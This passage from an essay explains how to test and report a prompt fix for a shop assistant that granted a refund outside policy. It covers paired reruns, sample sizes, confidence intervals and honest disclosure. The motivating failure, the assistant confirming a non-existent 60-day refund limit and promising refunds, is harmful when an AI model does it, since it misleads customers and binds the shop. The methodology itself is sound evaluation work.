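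The population is the set of conversations that the conclusion should cover, which here is every chat in which a customer asks for a late refund that the shop doesn't owe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of that kind. Clark made much the same distinction for words. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The shop needs the equivalent of generalized accuracy because next month's customers will write new messages.

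### Writing and splitting the prompts

The best prompts are real complaints drawn at random from the shop's records. If the shop has too few, the tester can write conversations that differ in four ways.

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Product | Kettle, winter coat, headphones, mattress |
| Wording | Polite, angry, rambling, full of typing mistakes |
| Pressure | Claims a 60-day limit, claims a manager's approval, threatens a bad review, pleads hardship |
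| Length | One, two, four or ten customer messages |

These values combine in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways. The tester can draw 60 combinations at random and write a conversation for each.

Every conversation should have its own story, because copying one complaint and changing the product adds little information. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of such copies with GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school maths problems that contains many versions of each template. When 100 problems were drawn from 100 templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With 10 versions of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Shared sources mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from 12 software projects, where the project explained only about 3% of the variation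 in a typical agent's results. Rewordings of one complaint are probably closer to the maths templates.

Before revising the sentence, the tester sets 40 conversations aside as held-out prompts. The other 20, plus the original kettle complaint, form a development set for trying out wordings. Conversations that come from the same complaint belong on the same side of the split. Qiu first split the maths templates separately at each level of difficulty, so most of the original questions on one side also appeared on the other in an easier or harder version. The overlap barely changed the main result. It could matter more to the shop, because a sentence revised to suit one version of a complaint also suits its near-copies.

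The tester also writes 40 conversations in which the assistant should give way, as with the valid claims described earlier. A run fails here if the assistant refuses, and the tester calculates the result for these conversations separately. Adding them doubles the test to 800 runs.

### Running the arms

The test needs a baseline arm and an arm with the fix. A placebo arm would add 200 runs. Each run replays a fixed set of turns in a new chat, and a colleague grades the transcripts without knowing which arm each came from.

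The two arms must differ only in the fix being tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned comparison in which one arm altered the program code before the agent saw it and the other did not. The tasks had the same names but were no longer the same tasks, so Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid.

The temperature should stay at the value the shop uses with customers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to get steadier results, because doing so can move variation from between runs to between questions. In one example, with true/false questions of evenly spread difficulty, temperature 0 triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

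The order of the runs matters because the provider can change the model during the test. Suppose the tester runs the whole baseline arm on Monday and the whole fixed arm on Tuesday, and an update on Monday night lowers the failure rate from 40% to 25% with either prompt. The fix would then seem to prevent 15 failures in every 100 runs, even though it had no effect. The tester can avoid this by interleaving the arms, running each conversation once in each arm, in an order decided by a coin toss, before moving on to the next. After all 40 conversations, the tester starts the second of five rounds. An update then affects both arms about equally, and comparing the rounds may show when it happened.

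The tester also decides in advance when to stop, in this case after five complete rounds. If the tester instead checked for significance after every round and stopped at the first significant result, a useless sentence would appear to have an effect about 14% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

### Choosing the number of prompts and runs

Jarmak recommends starting from the smallest difference that would change the decision and writing it down before the test. For example, the shop might keep the sentence only if it prevented at least 15 false promises in 100 disputes.

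With the invented variances used earlier, 0.04 between prompts and 0.2 within them, the variance of the estimated average effect is

0.04/40 + 2 × 0.2/(40 × 5) = 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003

The standard error is the square root of 0.003, or about 0.055. Miller gives a formula for the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect, which here becomes

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.055 ≈ 0.15

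The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it has an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is 15 percentage points. If the sentence has a smaller effect, the test may miss it.

| Prompts | Runs of each prompt per arm | Total runs | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 0.105 | 29 points |
| 40 | 5 | 400 | 0.055 | 15 points |
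| 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 0.039 | 11 points |
| 95 | 5 | 950 | 0.036 | 10 points |

Going from 5 to 20 runs per arm quadruples the number of runs but reduces the standard error less than adding 55 prompts does. With the same 400 runs, testing 200 prompts once per arm would give a slightly smaller standard error than the plan. But the tester would have to write five times as many conversations and would learn little about any one of them.

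If the 40 prompts are four versions each of ten complaints, the planned test is less sensitive to small effects. If three quarters of the between-prompt variance lies between complaints and the rest between versions of the same complaint, the variance of the estimated effect is 0.03/10 + 0.01/40 + 0.002 = 0.00525, and the smallest detectable effect rises from 15 to 20 points.

All these figures depend on the assumed variances, so the tester should estimate those variances from a pilot on the development set. An average failure rate isn't enough, because two tasks can have the same average but different variances. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other asking whether an argument was valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their results varied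 more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore help less on that task.

### Averaging within each prompt

The analysis first reduces the ten runs of each conversation to one number, the failure rate in the baseline arm minus the failure rate in the fixed arm. These four conversations illustrate the calculation.

| Conversation | Baseline failures | Failures with the fix | Difference |
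|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, claims a 60-day limit | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 |
| Headphones, claims a manager's approval | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.2 |
| Coat, one polite message | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Mattress, ten angry messages | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −0.2 |

The average of the 40 differences estimates the effect of the fix. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the 40 differences divided by √40. Suppose the average is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The standard error is then 0.055, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.28 ± 2.02 × 0.055, or 17 to 39 percentage points. The multiplier is 2.02 rather than 1.96 because the tester estimated the standard deviation from only 40 values.

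The conversations are the independent units in this calculation. Miller warns against pooling all the answers, because repeated answers to one question are not independent. If the assistant failed 80 of 200 baseline runs and 24 of 200 fixed runs, treating every run as independent would give a standard error of 0.042 and a confidence interval about a quarter too narrow.

Taking the difference within each conversation also removes much of the variation caused by some conversations being harder than others. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of different frontier models. If both arms have equal variance, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference compared with uncorrelated scores. Scores from two versions of a prompt on the same model are probably at least as strongly correlated as scores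 from two different models.

If several conversations share a source, the tester can calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for the similarity of results from the same source. Miller found that it was three times the ordinary standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. This kind of correction is unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups, and with 10 maths templates as the groups, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time.

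Jarmak gives a small example of the whole procedure. One configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 points on five tasks, mostly because of one task with a gap of 0.300. Jarmak then ran every task three times per configuration, averaged the three scores and compared the five pairs of averages. The lead shrank to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the gap on that task disappeared.

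### McNemar's test with one run per arm

A tester who can afford only 80 runs can run each of the 40 conversations once per arm and use McNemar's test on the discordant pairs. Suppose 14 conversations fail without the sentence and pass with it, and 2 do the opposite. If the sentence had no effect, the chance of a split at least as uneven, in either direction, would be

2 × (1 + 16 + 120) ÷ 2¹⁶ = 0.004

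This is strong evidence of an effect, but the tester has to calculate its size separately, as (14 − 2) ÷ 40, or 30 percentage points. The test also doesn't show whether the sentence harmed the two conversations that got worse or their results differed by chance. With five runs per arm, a change from no failures to four in either conversation would be much harder to attribute to chance.

The tester can't apply McNemar's test to the full plan as if it were 200 separate pairs. Suppose the sentence fixes two conversations that used to fail every time, and the other 38 pass every time in both arms. Five runs of each would give ten fail/pass pairs and a p-value of 0.002. That is good evidence about those two conversations, but for refund disputes in general the tester has only two discordant conversations, which give a p-value of 0.5.

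Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, used McNemar's test on a change much like the shop's. Their tool adds a diagnosis of a bug to the text a coding agent receives and does not change the agent. They ran five agents on 300 programming issues, once with the diagnosis and once without it, on each of two models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents solved 70.9% of the issues with the diagnosis and 48.5% without it. About 11 issues were solved only with the diagnosis for each one solved only without it.

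The researchers ran the test two more times in each arm with the second model, Qwen3.5, to measure how much results vary between runs. Every run with the diagnosis solved significantly more issues than every run without it. A placebo diagnosis of a different bug made little difference.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the experiment. McNemar's test assumes that the 300 issues are unrelated, but two software projects supplied 191 of them. However, with Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of solved issues rose in all 12 projects. The researchers also derived the diagnoses from the same tests they later used to judge the repairs, so the diagnoses could have helped only by passing on information from those tests. But the agent that gained most could already run the tests without the diagnosis, which is evidence against that explanation.

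### Small samples

The standard errors and confidence intervals above assume that the average of the results follows a bell curve (a normal approximation). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show how this assumption fails with little data. For a failure rate *p* measured in *n* runs, the usual standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a conversation passes all ten runs, this formula gives a standard error of zero, as though failure were impossible.

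| Failures in ten runs | Normal approximation | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% |

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 results. They found similar problems when comparing two models. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are alternatives designed for pass/fail results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

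Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, but the shop's 40 conversations are well below the few hundred that Bowyer and colleagues consider necessary. The tester can check the result with a permutation test, one of the methods Jarmak suggests for paired data. For each of the 40 differences, the tester randomly keeps or flips the sign, as if swapping the labels of the arms, and then averages the differences. After 10,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed 0.28. The test still requires the 40 conversations to be independent, though it doesn't require a bell curve.

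### Official guidance from 2026

Keller and colleagues propose a more elaborate analysis, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model from all the answers together. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, they show that it can give narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data. For a single comparison on 40 conversations, the average of the paired differences is easier to check.

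NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and invited comments until the end of March. Evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union followed in July with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to balance statistical power against cost when they choose the number of test items and runs, and to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The refund test is a test of that second kind, so the shop can use the general advice but won't find a ready-made procedure there.

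### When no run fails

If every run with the sentence passes, the tester can extend the 95% bound for a single pass to *n* passes. A prompt with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the bound becomes

upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Passes without a failure | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
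| 299 | just under 1% |

After ten passes, the assistant might still make a false promise in one conversation out of four. But if the tester knows the old prompt fails 40% of the time, those passes are strong evidence that the sentence helps, because the old prompt would pass ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time.

The bound's scope depends on what the tester ran. After 59 passes on the kettle conversation, it applies only to those four messages, but after one pass on each of 59 randomly drawn disputes, it applies to the average failure rate over all such disputes. If all 200 fixed runs in the plan passed, treating them as independent would give a bound of 1.5%, but the runs come from only 40 conversations. The safe choice is *n* = 40, which gives 7.2%.

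Requiring zero failures can also mean rejecting a good fix. A fix that lowers the failure rate to 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure.

### Withdrawing the fix and restoring it

Many researchers in psychology and education who study one person at a time use a reversal design. They record the person's behaviour without a treatment, introduce the treatment, withdraw it and restore it. Suppose a pupil interrupts less when a reward scheme starts, more when it stops and less again when it resumes. Another cause could explain this pattern only if it happened to change at the same three moments.

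The shop's tester can do something similar by removing the sentence after the first pass, running the messages again, and then putting it back. The run without the sentence is a new baseline, which can reveal a change since the original failure.

One run in each phase is still too few. If the conversation fails 40% of the time without the added sentence and the sentence has no effect, the three runs after the original failure have a 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 14% chance of being a pass (with the sentence), a failure (without it) and another pass (with it). If the sentence cuts the failure rate to 10%, the chance is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 32%. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, compared with 1.5 for a single pass. Single-case researchers usually take several measurements in each phase.

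A pupil may keep up a new habit after the rewards stop, which makes the withdrawal hard to interpret. A new chat contains nothing from the previous one, unless the product stores information between chats, so the tester can include or omit the sentence from run to run, as the interleaved plan does. Even a perfect reversal with one pupil doesn't show that the scheme works for others, so researchers repeat the study with more people, much as the tester adds more conversations.

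### Cost and a test in stages

Running the model costs little, but reading the transcripts takes hours. Smytzek and colleagues give Claude Haiku 4.5's list prices as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. If a run of the refund conversation uses 4,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, it costs 0.6 cents, and 400 runs cost $2.40. Reading 400 transcripts at a minute each takes almost seven hours. A language model can do much of the grading once someone has checked its grades against a person's.

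A single rerun is enough when a wrong decision would do little harm and is easy to undo. Suppose an employee approves every refund before any money leaves the shop, and anyone on the team can delete the sentence in a minute. The tester can rerun the conversation once, check that the reply makes sense and keep the sentence provisionally. If the pass was luck, the employee can still stop a wrong refund. But if the assistant's promises bind the shop as soon as the customer reads them, the sentence needs the full test.

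The tester can reject most useless sentences without doing all 400 runs by working in stages, starting with one pair and continuing only if the results are good enough. The percentages below compare a sentence that cuts the average failure rate from 40% to 10% with one that does nothing.

| Stage | Runs | Condition for success | Good sentence succeeds | Useless sentence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
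| One fresh pair on the original complaint | 2 | The run with the sentence passes | 90% | 60% |
| Ten pairs, each on a different development prompt | 20 | At most two failures with the sentence | 93% | 17% |
| Full test on the 40 held-out prompts | 400 | The 95% interval for the effect is entirely above zero | Over 99% | 2.5% |

Only about 10% of useless sentences reach the full test, so testing a useless sentence takes an average of 54 runs instead of 400. The baseline runs in the ten pairs also show whether the failure is common enough to study. If none of these ten runs fails, the old prompt's average failure rate is probably below 26%, and the full test may have little to detect.

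The first two stages reject about 16% of good sentences. The tester can retry a promising reject without biasing the final result, because the full test counts only new runs on held-out prompts. But if the tester rewrites the sentence after reading transcripts from the full test, those 40 conversations are no longer held out, and the new version needs a fresh set.

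## How to report the result of a single rerun

Many testers stop after one rerun because the stakes are low or nobody has time to read 400 transcripts. Their result can still help a colleague, or another company with the same problem, if the testers claim no more than the rerun showed.

### Five claims about a fix

A tester could make any of these claims about the refund sentence, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

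| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. The failure did not occur in one run with the fix | One run, judged by a rule that the tester set beforehand |
| 2. The fix lowers the failure rate on this prompt sequence | Repeated fresh runs of the sequence in both arms |
| 3. The content of the instruction is responsible | The same runs, plus repeated runs with several placebos and a paraphrase |
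| 4. The fix lowers the failure rate across a stated class of prompts | Runs in both arms on many held-out prompts from that class |
| 5. It does so without measured harm elsewhere | The same runs, plus runs in both arms on conversations where the fix could cause mistakes |

A single pair establishes only the first claim. It is weak evidence for the second unless earlier runs have shown that the old prompt nearly always fails. A report that relies on those runs has to include them.

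A tester can support the fourth claim without supporting the third. For example, the shop could find that the sentence works across 40 disputes and still not know whether a sentence about emoji would have worked too.

The fifth claim means little without a count. "The assistant accepted all ten valid claims we tried" is more informative than "no harm found", because readers can judge how much harm could go undetected in ten runs.

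### Three overstated reports

Suppose the tester tells the team about the rerun in one word: "Fixed." An accurate version is longer:

> The assistant kept to the 30-day limit in one rerun with the new sentence. We have not measured how often it fails with or without the sentence.

"Fixed" is a claim about every future conversation, so the new version replaces it with the number of runs and adds what the team still doesn't know. A good reply can be one the model rarely produces. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Phuong and others in which repeated trials showed that models' best scores came from outputs they seldom produced, meaning the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to.

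The tester might instead write, "The instruction solves the problem." This could become:

> We added a sentence forbidding refunds after 30 days. The assistant then kept to the limit in one rerun of this customer's messages. It might have done so without the sentence, and we have not tried other customers' messages.

"Solves" implies that the added sentence caused the pass, but the old prompt might also have passed on a rerun. "The instruction" implies that the sentence's content mattered, which the tester can't know without testing placebos. "The problem" could mean every customer who argues about a refund, so the reworded claim mentions only this customer's messages.

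The third report, "Confirmed in a controlled test", sounds the most scientific. A more accurate version describes the test:

> We sent the customer's four messages again in a new chat, with the same model and settings and one sentence added to the system prompt. That run passed. We compared it with the original conversation and did not rerun the old prompt.

The rerun was controlled in that the tester deliberately changed only one thing. But many readers will take "controlled" to mean that the tester also ran the old prompt for comparison, and "confirmed" to mean that the result settled the question.

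A controlled comparison can mislead even with hundreds of cases. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed one agent at a time and reran the system on 624 cases. The removed agents worked only after the ranking was complete, so they couldn't have affected it. The share of cases with the correct disease ranked first still differed between single runs, and the researchers attributed differences of 1 to 2.5 percentage points to chance. Someone who didn't know the order of the steps could have reported that a controlled test confirmed that an agent improved the diagnoses.

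If the tester runs the old prompt again, the report should include the result either way, even though the tester may be less eager to report that the old prompt passed. Depending on the result, the report could say "In two fresh runs, the assistant failed without the sentence and passed with it" or "The old prompt also passed when we ran it again."

### What to disclose

A report on a single rerun needs eight pieces of information. The entries for the shop are invented.

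| What to disclose | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and dates | The provider's dated version name; failure on March 2, rerun on March 4 |
| Settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, no fixed seed, at most 400 tokens per reply |
| Prompts and transcripts | Both system prompts and both conversations in full, without the customer's name and order number |
| Baseline | The original conversation, with no fresh run |
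| User turns | The original four messages, resent word for word, with new replies from the model |
| Number of runs | One with the fix, none without it |
| Fixes tried | One |
| Judge and criterion | The tester, who knew which run had the fix; a run fails if any of the first four replies grants or promises a refund outside the 30 days |

A report of a rerun needs to include more than the model's name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports whose scores differed by about ten points on the same benchmark, with nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which one to cite. The reports had used different agent programs, and the official program had changed in the meantime. They ask for the date of each run because the model behind a name can change. They also consider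 "greedy decoding" an incomplete description of the settings, since a provider may apply its own default limit on reply length.

Even a complete description may not let anyone repeat the test later, because the model may no longer be available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a self-audit of a study in which models had to identify the structure of prompts. By August 17, 2026, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available. If the shop's provider retires its model, the transcripts will be the only evidence left. Transcripts can also expose mistakes in the original analysis. Only one of the seven claims and assumptions in the self-audit remained strongly supported, and the researchers found every problem without collecting new data.

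Stating the number of runs matters because a report can otherwise present the best run as typical. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, two models had the same best score, 0.80, but one of them could not repeat it reliably.

The number of fixes tried matters for a similar reason. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall running experiments on whether listening to a song could change a person's age, a claim they expected no psychologist to believe. The experiments appeared to show that it could. Their remedy was to require authors to disclose how they had chosen their sample sizes and to report all their measures. A tester can likewise disclose how many sentences they tried before one passed, since a single pass on the tenth sentence is weaker evidence than a single pass on the first.

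Readers need the criterion to know what "passed" means. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to question descriptions that confuse a broad quality, such as effectiveness, with a specific way of counting. The shop's tester counted false refund promises, so the report shouldn't say the pass means the assistant now "handles refunds correctly".

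### Reporting standards for single cases

Psychologists and doctors already have standards for reporting experiments on one person. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (Tate, Perdices et al., 2016) contains a checklist of 26 items that experts agreed on through two surveys and a two-day meeting. In medicine, *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015 Statement* (Vohra, Shamseer et al., 2015) adapts a general checklist for clinical trials to N-of-1 trials, in which one patient alternates several times between a treatment and a comparison.

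Neither standard covers the shop's rerun. Tate and colleagues exclude the "pre–post" study, which lacks repeated measurements during the treatment. They consider a design only quasi-experimental if it has repeated measurements but switches from no treatment to treatment just once, because something else could have changed at the same time. The shop's tester has one measurement before the switch and one after.

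Several of Tate and colleagues' items are still useful. They ask authors to report changes to the procedure after the start, who was blinded, the sequence each participant completed, the raw data, and whether any adverse events occurred. The shop can report a retry, name the grader, publish the transcripts, and mention any new mistake in the rerun, even one that the shop's failure rule doesn't cover.

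Another item, procedural fidelity, covers how the researchers checked that they carried out each phase as planned. For the shop, this means checking the log to confirm that the prompt the model received included the new sentence. If the software was still using a saved copy of the old prompt, the fix could not have caused the pass.

Other items need changing. Reports of N-of-1 trials should describe any washout period, the time for one treatment's effect to wear off before the next begins, but separate chats usually don't need one. The anonymity rules apply to the customer whose messages the shop wants to publish.

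A single rerun doesn't have the high standing of an N-of-1 trial. Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues (2015) note in *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* that one ranking of medical evidence puts these trials at level 1 for decisions about an individual patient. But that patient will need treatment again, while the kettle customer is unlikely to resend the same four messages. Doctors also use these trials when a disease is too rare for a large study, whereas the shop can open another chat in a minute.

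Shamseer and colleagues include an example whose wording the shop could copy. A migraine patient took the herb feverfew for two weeks and a placebo for two weeks, then took both again in reverse order, without knowing which was which. She averaged 1.5 attacks a week on feverfew and 3.0 on the placebo. The report's conclusion is that feverfew showed clear efficacy "in this patient". "Clear" may be too strong for four periods, but "in this patient" limits the conclusion to her.

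Published N-of-1 trials often leave out basic information. Vohra and colleagues cite a review of 100 reports, of which 79% didn't identify the main outcome and 64% didn't mention whether adverse events had occurred. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which updates the general checklist, recommends using the existing extensions until they can be aligned with the new version.

### Stating the limits of generality

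Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (2017) that every empirical psychology paper should identify the populations to which its findings apply and justify that choice. They include populations of situations and test materials as well as people. Without such a statement, they argue, readers have to assume the broadest possible generalization. The shop could write:

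> We tested one customer's four messages, in English, with this model version and system prompt. We expect the sentence to help with other customers who misstate the refund period, because it repeats the rule they dispute, but we have not tested this. We have no evidence about valid claims, other languages or later versions of the model.

The second sentence is a prediction with a reason, which another tester can check. A colleague can also see from the statement which tests to run next.

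The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* concentrate on participants' ethnicity, social status and culture. A model has no such background, though the customers' language and manner may affect its replies. The guidelines also advise leaving room for limits that later research may find. This advice suits models well, because an update can suddenly introduce a new limit.

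According to FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, an entry in a glossary for teaching open research, readers may assume that any condition a COG statement leaves out has no theoretical relevance to whether the finding replicates. In a study of people, that is often reasonable for details such as the font of a questionnaire. With a model, even punctuation or an unrelated line in the system prompt might change the result, and the tester can't list every such detail. Attaching the exact prompts lets readers check for differences that the tester didn't think to mention.

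### What researchers report now

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of those 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The other 84% aren't necessarily wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the figure means many comparisons lack the analysis needed for strong claims, not that all reported differences are noise. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it does not directly address prompt-based fixes.

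In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) looked informally at charts from AI developers and found that many had no error bars. Most of the others either didn't explain what the bars meant or showed one standard error on each side of the score, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. He found only one report, by the research organization METR, that used 95% confidence intervals. If the shop ever plots results from repeated runs, it should state what the error bars represent.

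*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 papers from three leading conferences. Of these, 92% named the model, but only 16% gave its exact version. About 70% provided the prompts word for word, and 23% discussed prompting as a possible threat to their conclusions. Only 46.5% mentioned refining their prompts. For the rest, readers can't tell whether the prompts were first attempts or earlier versions went unreported.

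Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored how much twelve well-known benchmark papers disclosed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and four on simpler tests averaged 0.66. Only two of the twelve fully described how the researchers ran the models. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so another auditor might get somewhat different numbers.

### Whether to publish a single rerun

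One reason to publish a single rerun is that it can make a good bug report. The original failure proves that the assistant can make a false promise, and the transcript lets other people look for the same fault in their own products. They can also try the new sentence as a fix. If the shop included full prompts and transcripts, its report would be easier to check than xAI's account of its Grok fix or Anthropic's account of its length limit.

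A bug report normally lists steps that reproduce the fault. If the conversation fails 40% of the time, a developer who follows the steps once has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report. A developer who follows them five times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure. The shop should therefore run the old prompt several times and report how many runs failed, which also gives it the fresh baseline its test lacked.

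The case against publishing is that other people may shorten "passed in one rerun" to "works" and cite the result as proof. Even careful writers can drop qualifications. Bean and colleagues' 16.0% covers papers with "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests", but they later describe it as the share that "conducted any statistical testing", which would exclude a paper with error bars and no tests. Arawjo repeats the shorter version.

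Publishing only the reruns that pass would make single reruns even more misleading. Suppose 1,000 shops each have one failed conversation that fails 40% of the time when rerun. Each shop adds a useless sentence to its prompt and reruns the conversation once. About 600 will see a pass. If only those shops publish, readers will find about 600 apparent successes and no failures.

If all 1,000 shops instead ran a fresh pair and published the result whatever it was, readers could pool the reports and see that the sentences didn't help. Readers can only pool reports they can find, which is one reason Shamseer and colleagues want "N-of-1 trial" in the title of every such study.

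Readers might misuse the result, but that is a better reason to word it carefully than to keep it private. The shop has strong evidence that the failure can happen and very little that the added sentence prevents it, so the failure belongs in the title, as in "Assistant confirmed a 60-day refund limit that does not exist". The fix can go further down, as "one added sentence, one rerun, no false promise".
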